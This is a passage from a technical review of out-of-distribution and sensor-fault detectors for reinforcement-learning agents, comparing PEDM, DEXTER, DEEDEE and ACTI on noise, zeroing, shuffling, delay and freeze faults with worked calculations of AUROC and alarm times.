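| CartPole, one-step | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| CartPole, two-step | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Acrobot, one-step | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
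| Acrobot, two-step | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Reacher, one-step | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Reacher, two-step | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

PEDM averaged 0.59 and DEXTER 0.83. PEDM scored higher only on Reacher with light one-step noise. The difference in alarm times was just as clear. On CartPole with strong one-step noise, DEXTER+C raised the alarm after about 15 steps on average, while PEDM with the same kind of cumulative sum took 199. Missed faults count as the full episode length, about 200 steps, so PEDM missed nearly all of them. But DEXTER+C also did badly on Reacher with medium two-step noise, at 197 steps.

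Nasvytis and colleagues also tested two statistical methods for detecting changes in a stream of numbers. They describe these as only marginally better than PEDM on CartPole and Acrobot, but the gap looks larger in their own scores, where one of the two methods, OCD, averaged 0.73 against PEDM's 0.55. OCD looks for a shift in the mean, and strongly correlated noise resembles one for a few steps at a time. On Reacher, both methods scored close to 0.5 and in most cases raised an alarm almost as soon as the episode began.

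DEXTER doesn't lead on every kind of change. On CartPole with severe dynamics changes, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00 and DEXTER between 0.55 and 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the gap to DEXTER's need for a longer stretch of readings. In a November 2026 comparison that included other sensor faults, Mittag and colleagues measured averages of 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER.

### Why PEDM reacted on Reacher

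According to the appendix of the 2024 paper, the published AUROC is two-sided. If a detector scores below 0.5, the paper reports 1 minus that value, so a fall in the prediction error also counts as a detection. PEDM's scores of 0.81 to 0.87 on Reacher could therefore come from prediction errors that were either higher or lower on the faulty steps.

The calculation for a constant quantity predicts such a fall. With $w = 1$, one-step correlation makes the error variance 20 times smaller. For normally distributed errors on a single channel, a clean step then has the larger error with probability

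$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{20} \approx 0.86$$

The ordinary AUROC would be 0.14, and the paper would report 0.86. The predicted value for two-step correlation is 0.50. Both values are very close to PEDM's results on Reacher.

Reacher probably fits this calculation better than CartPole because its reading includes the target's position, which stays fixed within an episode but changes between episodes. The last reading is the best available clue, so $w$ should be fairly large. In CartPole, a good policy keeps most readings near zero, and a network can predict values near zero without relying much on a noisy reading. Acrobot is harder to explain because its readings vary widely, yet PEDM hardly reacted to either kind of correlation.

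The alarm times don't fit the explanation either. With the cumulative sum, PEDM raised the alarm on Reacher's one-step noise after 18 to 21 steps. The published rule raises an alarm only when scores rise, so either PEDM's errors rose or the implementation also raised alarms when scores fell.

### Whether the noise kept its strength

Keeping the noise equally strong requires an extra step. Nasvytis and colleagues generated it with the Python library statsmodels, whose setting for the noise level, according to the documentation by statsmodels, is the standard deviation of the fresh draws $\varepsilon_t$. The errors themselves have a larger variance, because part of each one carries over into the next:

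$$\operatorname{Var}(e_t) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_t)}{1-\phi^2}$$

With $\phi = 0.95$, this is about ten times the variance of the fresh draws. Without rescaling, the noise variance would also jump tenfold at the onset, and the test would measure something much easier.

The published scores suggest that they did rescale the noise. Two-step correlation leaves $\rho_1$ at zero, so a tenfold jump in variance would raise PEDM's error variance tenfold for any $w$, giving an AUROC of about 0.81 on a single constant channel. Nasvytis and colleagues ran this single-channel case as a control, with a constant state and only noise in the channel. PEDM scored 0.50 for two-step correlation and 0.51 for one-step. DEXTER scored 0.83 and 0.89 on the same data, so the change was detectable.

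A smaller difference in strength is still possible because statsmodels, by default, keeps the first values of each series, which start near zero. A rescaled one-step series has only about 64% of its final variance after ten steps and 95% after thirty. If the correlated series began when the fault did, the noise would have been unusually weak at first, which could have helped DEXTER.

### DEEDEE keeps two statistics

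DEXTER computes 794 statistics per channel and window. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the windows and isolation forests but reduced the list to two. The first statistic is the mean of the ten readings. The second measures how similar the last reading is to the nine before it:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{9} (o_{10} - o_i)^2, \qquad q = 1.5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{\lambda^2}\right)$$

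If all ten readings are equal, $d$ is 0 and the similarity $q$ is 1.5. The further the last reading lies from the others, the closer $q$ gets to zero. The width $\lambda$ sets how quickly $q$ falls, and Aljaafari and colleagues tune it on 100 episodes. The factor of 1.5 does not affect the result, because an isolation forest places its cuts relative to the range of the data.

They tested DEEDEE on CartPole and Reacher with the same sensor noise, using 45 episodes for training and 100 for testing. The next table averages the AUROCs over the three noise levels. The last two columns show versions of DEEDEE that each use only one of its statistics.

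| Body and correlation | DEXTER | DEEDEE | Mean only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, one-step | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| CartPole, two-step | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Reacher, one-step | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Reacher, two-step | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

DEEDEE's average score was about 0.05 higher than DEXTER's. Nearly all of this difference comes from the three Reacher cases with two-step noise, and in the other nine cases the two detectors scored almost the same. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat DEXTER in 7 of the 12 cases and PEDM in all of them. In their printed scores, however, DEEDEE beat DEXTER in 6 cases and tied in 1, and it lost to PEDM on Reacher with strong one-step noise, 0.82 to 0.87.

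DEEDEE reduces computation much more than it improves accuracy. Training on 45 episodes of another robot-arm task took DEEDEE about 2 seconds, PEDM 4 minutes and DEXTER 20 minutes.

### Why two simple statistics respond to correlation

Neither of DEEDEE's statistics measures correlation directly, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why the statistics detect it. For a constant quantity, the answer follows from the noise formula. Averaging ten readings largely cancels independent errors but not correlated ones. Correlation also shrinks the sum of squared distances $d$, because readings close in time have similar errors.

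| Noise, with variance $\sigma^2$ | Variance of the window mean | Average $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $0.10\,\sigma^2$ | $18\,\sigma^2$ |
| One-step, 0.95 | $0.85\,\sigma^2$ | $3.9\,\sigma^2$ |
| Two-step, 0.95 | $0.46\,\sigma^2$ | $11\,\sigma^2$ |

One-step correlation increases the variance of the window mean by a factor of 8.5. A detector that scored only how far this mean lies from its usual value would have an AUROC of about 0.79 on a single constant channel. Aljaafari and colleagues report 0.80 for the mean alone on CartPole. The calculation gives roughly the right size of effect, but the close match is partly luck because CartPole has four channels and its readings change over time.

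Two-step correlation doesn't change the size of a one-step prediction error, but it raises the variance of the window mean more than fourfold. PEDM therefore missed a fairly simple trace that appears as soon as a detector combines several readings.

The other 792 statistics may even have been a disadvantage. An isolation forest picks a random statistic for each cut, so if only a few statistics respond to a fault, most cuts don't help detect it. This could explain why the similarity measure alone averaged slightly more than the full DEXTER.

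These results cover one kind of fault, and the test suits both detectors. DEXTER and DEEDEE average their scores over all channels, which works well when every channel becomes faulty at the same time. If only one of HalfCheetah's 17 channels were faulty and its score rose from 0.45 to 0.65, the average would rise by only 0.012. Aljaafari and colleagues name this dilution as a risk for bodies with many channels. Both detectors also give each channel its own forest, so neither score would change if a fault broke only the relationship between channels and left each one looking normal.

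## 2026: noise, zeroed channels and scrambled channels under stricter tests

In the tests from 2021 to 2025, researchers chose the strength of each fault by hand. Danesh and Fern also compared the faulty end of an episode with its clean beginning, which can inflate a detector's score. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew addressed both problems in 2026. Their *OOD-RL-Bench*, released in July, tests eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander and compares each faulty run with a clean copy. In November, they extended it to six environments, including HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid in MuJoCo, and set the fault strengths before running any detector. The best detectors caught noise, zeroed channels and scrambled channels almost perfectly in July, but PEDM and DEXTER did much worse on the weakest faults in the November tests.

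### A clean copy of every faulty run

Mittag and colleagues inject sensor faults into the record, starting one third of the way through a run, at step 166 of 500 in LunarLander and step 333 of 1,000 in the MuJoCo tasks.

A detector's score often rises during an episode even when nothing is wrong, for example because the end of a landing is harder to predict than the descent. To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues labelled the last two thirds of completely clean runs as faulty. A detector should have an AUROC of 0.5 on these labels, but PEDM scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and a detector that measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge reached 0.81. To correct for the effect, they compare the faulty steps with the same time steps in a clean run with the same random seed. This lowered PEDM's average AUROC over all nine faults from 0.935 to 0.874.

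### Four ways to corrupt a record

Each fault has a severity $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. In the formulas, $s_{t,i}$ is the healthy value of channel $i$ at step $t$, and $d_i$ is that channel's standard deviation in the clean run.

- Gaussian noise adds a fresh random number to every channel at every step: $o_{t,i} = s_{t,i} + \varepsilon_{t,i}$, where $\varepsilon_{t,i}$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma d_i$.
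- Random zeroing sets each channel to zero with probability $0.8\sigma$ at each step, independently of the other channels and steps.
- Shuffling picks $\max(1, \lfloor \sigma n \rfloor)$ of the $n$ channels and puts their values after the onset in random order: $o_{t,i} = s_{j(t),i}$, where $j(t)$ runs through the faulty steps in that order.
- A regime switch shifts every channel and spreads out its values: $o_{t,i} = m_i + (1+2\sigma)(s_{t,i} - m_i) + 2\sigma d_i$. Here $m_i$ is the channel's mean, and $d_i$ comes from the steps before the onset.

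Mittag and colleagues specify only how the regime switch changes the mean and variance, and this formula is one way to produce that change. The July description multiplies the variance by $1+2\sigma$, while the November description multiplies it by $(1+2\sigma)^2$, as the formula does. In engineering terms, the result is an offset and a gain error on every channel at once.

The next table shows all four faults at severity 0.5 on one channel with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The healthy values and the random draws are made up.

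| Step after onset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Noise | −1.1 | −1.5 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Random zeroing | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Shuffled | 0.5 | −1.4 | 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Regime switch | −1.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Shuffling is possible only in a stored record, because a shuffled channel can show a value at step 170 that the healthy sensor first produced at step 480. Mittag and colleagues intend it to imitate cross-talk between sensors, or software that assigns readings to the wrong signals. A real mix-up would probably look different. If a program swapped the lander's tilt with its height, both columns would still change smoothly from step to step, and only their ranges and their relation to the other channels would be wrong.

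### Zeroing LunarLander's eight readings

At severity 0.1, random zeroing selects each channel with probability 0.08. The chance that it selects at least one of LunarLander's eight channels at a given step is

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^8 = 1 - 0.513 \approx 0.49$$

About 49% of steps therefore have at least one selected channel. In flight, the two leg-contact flags are already zero, so only the other six channels can change, and the share of steps with an altered reading drops to $1 - 0.92^6 \approx 39\%$.

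After touchdown, the flags switch to 1, while the velocities and tilt of a craft at rest are close to zero, as is its position if it stands on the pad. Zeroing a flag makes a leg appear to leave the ground for one step, but zeroing any other channel has little effect. At severity 0.1, at least one flag is zeroed in about 15% of these steps.

Mittag and colleagues point out that exact zeros are rare in clean data. A program that checked the six non-flag channels for an exact zero would need no training and would find the fault in flight after about 2.5 steps on average. It would also work on a real robot if the robot's software filled gaps with exact zeros.

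### Near-perfect scores in July

Mittag and colleagues fitted their eight detectors to 30 clean runs of a single trained agent and tested them on 20 faulty runs per fault. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each of the four faults.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Random zeroing | time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
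| Shuffled channels | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |

The time-series detector computes simple statistics, such as means and variances, over a sliding window of readings. It resembles DEXTER but uses far fewer statistics. The kernel density detector scores a reading by how rare similar readings were in the clean runs. At a threshold that catches 95% of the faulty steps, these detectors would flag at most 0.6% of the clean steps.

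The faults were probably strong. Mittag and colleagues leave the main severities to a configuration file, but they also tested PEDM on one dynamics change, scaled movement, at five severities. Its AUROC rose from 0.61 at severity 0.1 to 0.93 at severity 0.8, the same as in their main comparison. If the sensor faults also had a severity of 0.8, the noise was 80% as large as each channel's normal variation, zeroing affected at least one channel in 99.97% of steps, and shuffling affected six of the eight channels.

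Some faults are also easier to find in simulated sensors than they would be in real ones. The noise fault applies to all eight channels, including the leg flags, which can only be 0 or 1 when healthy. If a leg touches the ground for 40% of a run, its flag has a standard deviation of 0.49. Even at severity 0.2, the flag then gets noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 and can read impossible values such as 0.07 or −0.12. Noise is similarly easy to find in Acrobot's sines and cosines.

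### Choosing severity without looking at detectors

PEDM's rise from 0.61 to 0.93 shows how much the setting affects whether a fault counts as "easy" or "hard". A researcher who picks severities after seeing the scores can, even unintentionally, favour one detector or make a fault look trivial. Mittag and colleagues avoided this in November by choosing the severities from the data alone.

They applied each fault at a range of severities, using one pilot agent and 20 random starts, and measured how much the record changed. One measure was the root-mean-square difference between corrupted and clean readings. They then fitted a curve that never decreases with severity and picked five severity levels, at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect they could reach.

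A fault had to produce five distinct levels to qualify. Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed. Only noise, random zeroing, the regime switch and a stuck motor passed in all six environments, and the study's overall scores cover only these four. Mittag and colleagues had planned to require at least six faults per environment, but before testing any detector they saw that this was not achievable and lowered the minimum to four.

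Shuffling failed in Acrobot because it gave too few distinct levels. Acrobot has only six channels, so the number of shuffled channels can take at most six values.

The formulas give a rough idea of the settings behind the five levels. Noise changes a channel by a root-mean-square amount of $\sigma d_i$, so its effect grows in proportion to severity. The effect of zeroing grows with the square root of the zeroing probability, so 4% of the maximum probability produces 20% of the maximum effect. The next table assumes that severity 1 gives the largest effect.

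| Effect level | Noise, as a share of the channel's standard deviation | Zeroing probability per channel | LunarLander steps with a selected channel | Regime switch: shift in standard deviations, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.03 | 23% | 0.4, ×1.4 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.13 | 67% | 0.8, ×1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.29 | 93% | 1.2, ×2.2 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.51 | 99.7% | 1.6, ×2.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.80 | 100% | 2.0, ×3.0 |

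Even the weakest noise is large. If a channel oscillates once every 100 steps with an amplitude of 1, its standard deviation is 0.71 and the weakest noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. That is more than twice the largest healthy change between steps (0.06). Choosing severities blindly keeps the researcher from favoring a detector, but the scale still starts at a fifth of a very large maximum, and a real sensor fault could be much milder.

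### A detector that averages over twenty steps

The November study also introduced a detector, Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI). The idea comes from physics, where researchers compare how likely a process is forwards and backwards in time. ACTI works in four steps:

1. A forward model, fitted to clean runs, predicts the next reading from the current reading and action. A reverse model predicts the current reading from the next one and the same action.
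2. Each model treats its errors as normally distributed, which turns them into likelihoods $q_f$ and $q_r$. ACTI takes the difference of their logarithms, $c_t = \log q_f(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t) - \log q_r(o_t \mid o_{t+1}, a_t)$.
3. It compares this difference with its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $v_t$ at the same time step of separate clean runs: $z_t = |c_t - \mu_t| / v_t$.
4. The anomaly score is the average of the last 20 values of $z$.

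The reverse model was unnecessary. ACTI-Forward, which uses only the forward model, had an AUROC within 0.002 of the full detector's and raised the alarm about two steps earlier, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it instead. Leaving out the actions lowered the AUROC by only 0.010. For sensor faults, even this small benefit from including actions might shrink under live injection. In a record corrupted afterwards, the actions still fit the true readings, which gives a detector information it wouldn't have if the agent had acted on the corrupted readings.

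Most of the benefit came from averaging. At the middle severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but delayed the alarm from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. For example, if a weak fault raises a normally distributed score by half a standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.64. Averaging 20 independent scores divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{20}$, which raises the AUROC to 0.94. Real scores are correlated from step to step, so the gain is smaller.

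PEDM's score is still the error of a single prediction. ACTI's mean lead over PEDM is 0.041, about the size of the gain from averaging, so smoothing PEDM's score might close much of the gap. PEDM would remain slower, taking 222 microseconds per step compared with 1.7 for ACTI. DEXTER takes about 18 milliseconds per step.

### Results by severity

For the November test, Mittag and colleagues trained ten agents per environment and treated each as a separate repetition of the experiment, with its own clean runs and fitted detectors. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the four faults and five severities.

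| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| PEDM | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.981 |
| DEXTER | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.958 |
| Time-series features | 0.913 | 0.698 | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.974 |

Scores were higher on the MuJoCo robots than on the two simpler bodies. The time-series detector, which had done best on three of the four sensor faults in July, did poorly on Acrobot.

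At the weakest severity, ACTI averaged 0.923 across all six environments, PEDM 0.827 and DEXTER 0.780. At the two strongest levels, the differences shrank to about 0.01 or 0.02. The sixth environment is a simplified version of the video game Breakout, where the readings come from images.

These overall scores include the stuck motor, which is a dynamics change, and Mittag and colleagues report no separate November scores for noise, zeroing or the regime switch. The averages still limit what those scores could be. All four faults count equally, so PEDM's four scores at the weakest severity add up to 3.31. If PEDM scored between 0.5 (guessing) and 1.0 on the stuck motor, it averaged between 0.77 and 0.94 on the three sensor faults. The same calculation gives 0.71 to 0.87 for DEXTER and at least 0.90 for ACTI. PEDM and DEXTER therefore missed a meaningful share of the weak sensor faults, unless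 they did worse than guessing on the motor.

Random zeroing probably explains part of this. At the weakest level, no channel is zeroed at about 77% of LunarLander's faulty steps, but those steps are still labelled faulty. PEDM uses two neighbouring readings, so a zero can affect its score at about 41% of the steps. Even if PEDM scored all of those above every clean step and did no better than chance on the rest, its AUROC would be only 0.41 + 0.59/2 ≈ 0.70. ACTI averages over 20 steps, which almost always include a zeroed channel, so it has an advantage that has little to do with how well it predicts. For an operator who needs only one alarm, PEDM would work almost as well here.

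Alarm times were also less impressive than in July. With thresholds that flag about 5% of clean steps, ACTI took 11.1 steps to raise an alarm, PEDM 12.5 and DEXTER 46.4, averaged over all severities. Raising alarms at random on 5% of steps would take 19 steps on average. A run without an alarm counts as a delay until the end of the episode, so a few missed faults can raise the averages a lot.

### Why shuffled channels can pass as healthy

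Shuffling keeps a channel's values and changes only their order in time. A detector that scored one channel of one reading at a time would get an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the faulty steps and their clean copies contain the same set of values. To find the fault, a detector has to compare channels with each other or readings with earlier ones.

The table shows the November AUROCs for shuffled channels, averaged over five severities. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a reading lies from the clean average, accounting for which channels usually vary together.

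| Detector | What it compares | LunarLander | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | channels within one reading | 0.647 | 0.705 | 0.668 | 0.531 |
| Mahalanobis | channels within one reading | 0.600 | 0.816 | 0.788 | 0.906 |
| Cumulative sum | each channel with its mean, over time | 0.390 | 0.481 | 0.368 | 0.394 |
| Time-series features | each channel over a window | 0.940 | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.836 |
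| DEXTER | each channel over a window | 0.886 | 0.785 | 0.755 | 0.757 |
| PEDM | next reading with its prediction | 0.932 | 0.943 | 0.880 | 0.957 |
| ACTI | transitions, averaged over 20 steps | 0.956 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.99 |

The best score on LunarLander fell from 0.999 in July to 0.956, and the time-series detector's score fell from 0.999 to 0.940. The weaker settings are the most likely cause. At the lowest level, shuffling may affect just one channel, and if that channel is a leg flag that never changes after the onset, shuffling leaves the record unchanged. But the agents also differed, as Mittag and colleagues used ten new ones and replaced 5% of their actions with random ones.

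The Mahalanobis detector does fairly well on the MuJoCo robots, even though it scores each time step separately. A running robot's joints move in coordination, so shuffling one joint's readings produces combinations that don't occur in a healthy gait. Suppose two channels each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. If both read 1, the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1. If one reads 1 and the other −1, each value is still ordinary by itself, but the squared distance is 40.

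The cumulative sum scores below 0.5 because shuffling lowers its total. If a healthy channel reads 1 for five steps and then −1 for five, an upward sum with an allowance of 0.5 reaches 2.5. If shuffling makes the same values alternate, the sum never exceeds 0.5. The broken sensor therefore gets a lower anomaly score than the working one, as correlated noise did with one-step prediction.

DEXTER and the time-series detector do worse on the robots than on LunarLander, possibly because a robot's joints move quickly. For a channel that follows a sine wave with a period of $N$ steps, shuffling multiplies the average squared change between neighbouring readings by

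$$\frac{1}{2\sin^2(\pi/N)}$$

A slow wave with a period of 100 steps gives a factor of about 500, while a fast one with a period of 8 steps gives only 3.4. PEDM and ACTI also use the other channels to predict where a joint should be, so they depend less on smooth motion.

### Live sensor faults in other 2026 tests

Other researchers injected sensor faults while the agent was acting, but their results are hard to compare with these AUROCs. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* tested offsets, drift, dropouts, spikes, stuck sensors and contact-sensor faults on four-legged robots simulated in MuJoCo. On one robot, the Go2, the paper's monitor raised an alarm in 454 of 640 faulty episodes (71%) and in none of 64 fault-free ones. A simpler detector, which counted readings more than two standard deviations from their normal value at that point in the stride, never raised an alarm.

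The thresholds were much stricter than those of Mittag and colleagues, because each was the highest value from a set of fault-free episodes, some of which included a shove. That makes the 71% result more relevant to a robot that has to run for hours without a false alarm. The test gives little information about how quickly the monitor detects faults, because the faults began at the first step and the monitor could not raise an alarm before step 274.

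In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) tested 21 HalfCheetah agents in MuJoCo with eight disturbances, including noisy sensor readings, that began partway through evaluation. Their monitor estimates how much information the reading and action share with the next reading, along with three related quantities. It raised an alarm in 89.3% of trials, compared with 44.0% for a monitor that tracked only the reward. They note that moderate sensor noise often doesn't show up in the reward because the agent partly compensates for it.

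The comparison favours the information monitor, because a trial counts as detected if any of the monitor's four quantities ever moves more than three standard deviations from its baseline. The reward monitor took a median of 184 time windows to raise an alarm. Over 184 independent windows, one normally distributed quantity from an undisturbed run would cross the limit by chance 39% of the time, and at least one of four independent quantities would do so 86% of the time. Overlapping windows and correlated quantities reduce these figures, but the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate on undisturbed runs.

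In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues tested recovery instead of detection. When they added 0.1 to a single joint-angle reading of a simulated Ant, none of their trained agents could still walk. The root-mean-square change across all 27 channels was only about 0.02, which is less than the weakest November noise if the channels typically vary by more than 0.1. Severity levels based on how much the data changes can therefore leave out faults that stop a robot from walking.

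The agent consists of several networks, each of which receives a different random selection of the channels, so some don't use the broken sensor. The agent combines the networks' proposed actions, giving more weight to the confident ones, and keeps training each network towards the combined action. On Ant, the agent recovered almost all of its original reward within 100 episodes when the networks received 50% or 70% of the channels, but it did not recover when every network received all of them.

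## 2026: delayed and frozen readings, whose values look healthy one at a time

Every reading from a delayed or frozen sensor was correct at an earlier moment, so it passes a range check. In the 2026 tests on LunarLander, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.697 and later 0.733 on delayed readings, compared with 0.999 and 0.956 on shuffled channels. The tests included frozen motors but no frozen sensors.

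### The delay injector

Mittag and colleagues inject the delay into the record. From the onset, they replace each reading with an older one:

$$o_t = s_{t-k}, \qquad k = \lceil 10\,\sigma \rceil$$

A severity of 0.1 delays all channels by one step, and a severity of 1 delays them by ten. The recorded actions stay unchanged, so each late reading appears next to an action that the agent chose from the current reading.

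A frozen reading is a delay that grows by one step at every step. If all channels repeat their last healthy value, then

$$o_t = s_{t^*-1} = s_{t-k_t}, \qquad k_t = t - t^* + 1$$

At the onset the reading is one step old, ten steps later it is eleven steps old, and so on.

A real delay often looks like a freeze at first. If a sensor's messages suddenly take three steps longer, nothing new arrives for three steps, and software that holds the last value repeats it during that time. The injector instead jumps back three steps and replays readings already in the record. The table shows which step each reading comes from when the fault begins at step 11.

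| Step | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected delay of 3 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Late messages, last value held | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Frozen | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### Late readings in CartPole

Take a detector that has learned CartPole's equations perfectly, and let $F$ be the function that gives the next state from the current state and push. After the onset, the delayed record shows $s_{t-k}$ followed by $s_{t-k+1}$. The cart really did make that transition, but the push behind it was $a_{t-k}$, and the record shows $a_t$. The residual is therefore

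$$r_{t+1} = F(s_{t-k},\, a_{t-k}) - F(s_{t-k},\, a_t)$$

The residual is zero if the old push and the current push agree, and otherwise it is the difference between the effects of a left push and a right push. With the constants in OCaml's port of CartPole, one push from rest changes the cart's velocity by about 0.195 and the pole's angular velocity by about 0.293 in the opposite direction. Opposite pushes therefore produce a difference of about 0.39 in the cart's velocity and 0.59 in the pole's angular velocity.

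Here is an example with a delay of two steps and made-up pushes (R for right, L for left).

| Step after onset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push in the record | R | L | R | R | L | R |
| Push that moved the cart | L | R | R | L | R | R |
| Residual, cart velocity | −0.39 | 0.39 | 0 | −0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Residual, angular velocity | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0 |

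The residuals in position and angle stay at zero throughout, because a push changes the velocities first and the positions only one step later.

The size of the residual doesn't depend on the length of the delay, so a reading one step late can produce the same error as one ten steps late. Detection depends on how often the two pushes differ. If an agent strictly alternated between left and right, every odd delay would be obvious and every even delay would be invisible after the onset. Severity in this test measures the age of the readings, which has little to do with how easily this kind of detector can find the fault.

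A detector that ignores the actions cannot detect the delay after the first few steps, because any two neighbouring readings in the delayed record are also neighbours in the clean run. The same holds for a window of ten readings that lies entirely after the onset.

### A frozen position and a frozen velocity

Suppose only the position sensor freezes. The detector predicts the next reading by adding 0.02 seconds' worth of velocity to the stuck value, but the sensor repeats that value, so the residual is $-0.02\,v_t$. Its magnitude is 0.004 at a speed of 0.2 and zero when the cart stands still. The latest push doesn't affect the residual, because the simulator computes the new position from the old velocity, as the CartPole code published by Google (2020) also shows.

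A frozen velocity is much easier to detect. Each push should change the reading by about 0.195, but the frozen reading stays the same, so the detector's prediction is wrong by that amount at every step. The next table gives typical sizes for a cart with $v = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.1$. The right-hand column is for a true value that has moved one push away from the frozen value, or 0.01 radians away for the angle.

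| Frozen channel | Residual in that channel | Largest residual elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.004 | 0 |
| Cart velocity | 0.195 | 0.004 |
| Angle | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Angular velocity | 0.29 | 0.006 |

After the onset, these residuals are nearly the same as for a zeroed channel, since both faults hold the reading constant. But at the onset, zeroing the position of a cart at 0.1 makes the reading jump by 0.1, whereas freezing it causes no jump. A learned model that is typically off by 0.01 on clean runs would miss a frozen position or angle from start to finish.

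When the whole reading freezes, both velocities have a large residual at every step, whether or not the pushes agree. A one-step predictor can therefore detect a complete freeze more easily than a fixed delay. Even a model that isn't given the actions could detect it, because the velocities change at every push in a clean run.

### Results on LunarLander

In July, PEDM had the highest AUROC on delayed readings, at 0.697. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps, it also flagged 85% of the clean ones. Mittag and colleagues had set PEDM's threshold in advance, at the highest score on held-out clean steps. With that threshold, the alarm took 322.8 steps on average, counting a run without an alarm as 334 steps, the maximum. Twenty runs would have this average if one raised an alarm after 110 steps and the other 19 raised none.

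The fastest detector, based on time-series features, took 72.6 steps. Its AUROC was only 0.533, so many of its alarms were probably false and just happened to come after the onset.

The November scores separate the detectors clearly. Mittag and colleagues average them over five delay levels and ten agents.

| Detector | What it compares | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | next reading with a prediction from reading and action | 0.733 |
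| Forward reconstruction error | the same, with a single network | 0.688 |
| ACTI | transitions with their actions, averaged over 20 steps | about 0.68 |
| DEXTER+C | running sum of DEXTER's scores | 0.570 |
| Ensemble disagreement | several predictions with each other | 0.518 |
| ACTI without actions | transitions between readings | 0.517 |
| DEXTER | each channel over a window | 0.508 |
| Mahalanobis | each reading with the clean average | 0.504 |

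The three detectors above 0.6 all make the comparison the CartPole calculation suggests, checking the actual next reading against what the recorded action should have produced. Ensemble disagreement also receives the action but scores lower. It measures how much several networks' predictions differ, without checking them against the next reading. On delayed data, the networks receive familiar readings and presumably agree.

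Leaving out the actions cost ACTI only 0.010 on average over the four faults in the main comparison. Here it cost about 0.16.

A simple model connects PEDM's July figures. It assumes that a share $q$ of the faulty steps scores above every clean step and the rest look exactly like clean steps. The AUROC is then $0.5 + q/2$, so an AUROC of 0.697 gives a $q$ of about 39%. To catch 95% of all faulty steps, the threshold would have to be low enough to flag 92% of the faulty steps that look clean. It would then also flag 92% of the clean steps, which is not far from the reported 85%. For November, the same model gives a $q$ of 47%.

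If those steps were spread evenly through the run, any 20 faulty steps would contain eight or nine that stand out, and averaging should have brought ACTI's score close to 1. Its score of about 0.68 suggests that the steps that stand out come in clusters, separated by long stretches where the delay has no visible effect.

The order is different in Breakout, the simplified video game, and the CartPole calculation doesn't explain why. DEXTER+C led with 0.720, ACTI without actions scored 0.662, and PEDM scored only 0.540.

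### How long the lander is at rest

The long stretches without a trace of the fault could be due to a lander standing on the ground. Its readings don't change, so a delayed reading equals the current one, but those steps still count as faulty.

Mittag and colleagues don't report how much of each run the lander spends at rest, and this is hard to infer from the environment's rules. According to the Farama Foundation, an episode ends once the lander has come to rest, but the benchmark's records have a fixed length of 500 steps. Either the lander keeps moving for all 500 steps, the recording continues after the landing, or a new flight begins within the same record. The same uncertainty applies to Acrobot, where Danesh and Fern's trained agent reached its target after about 79 steps, but the November onset comes at step 167.

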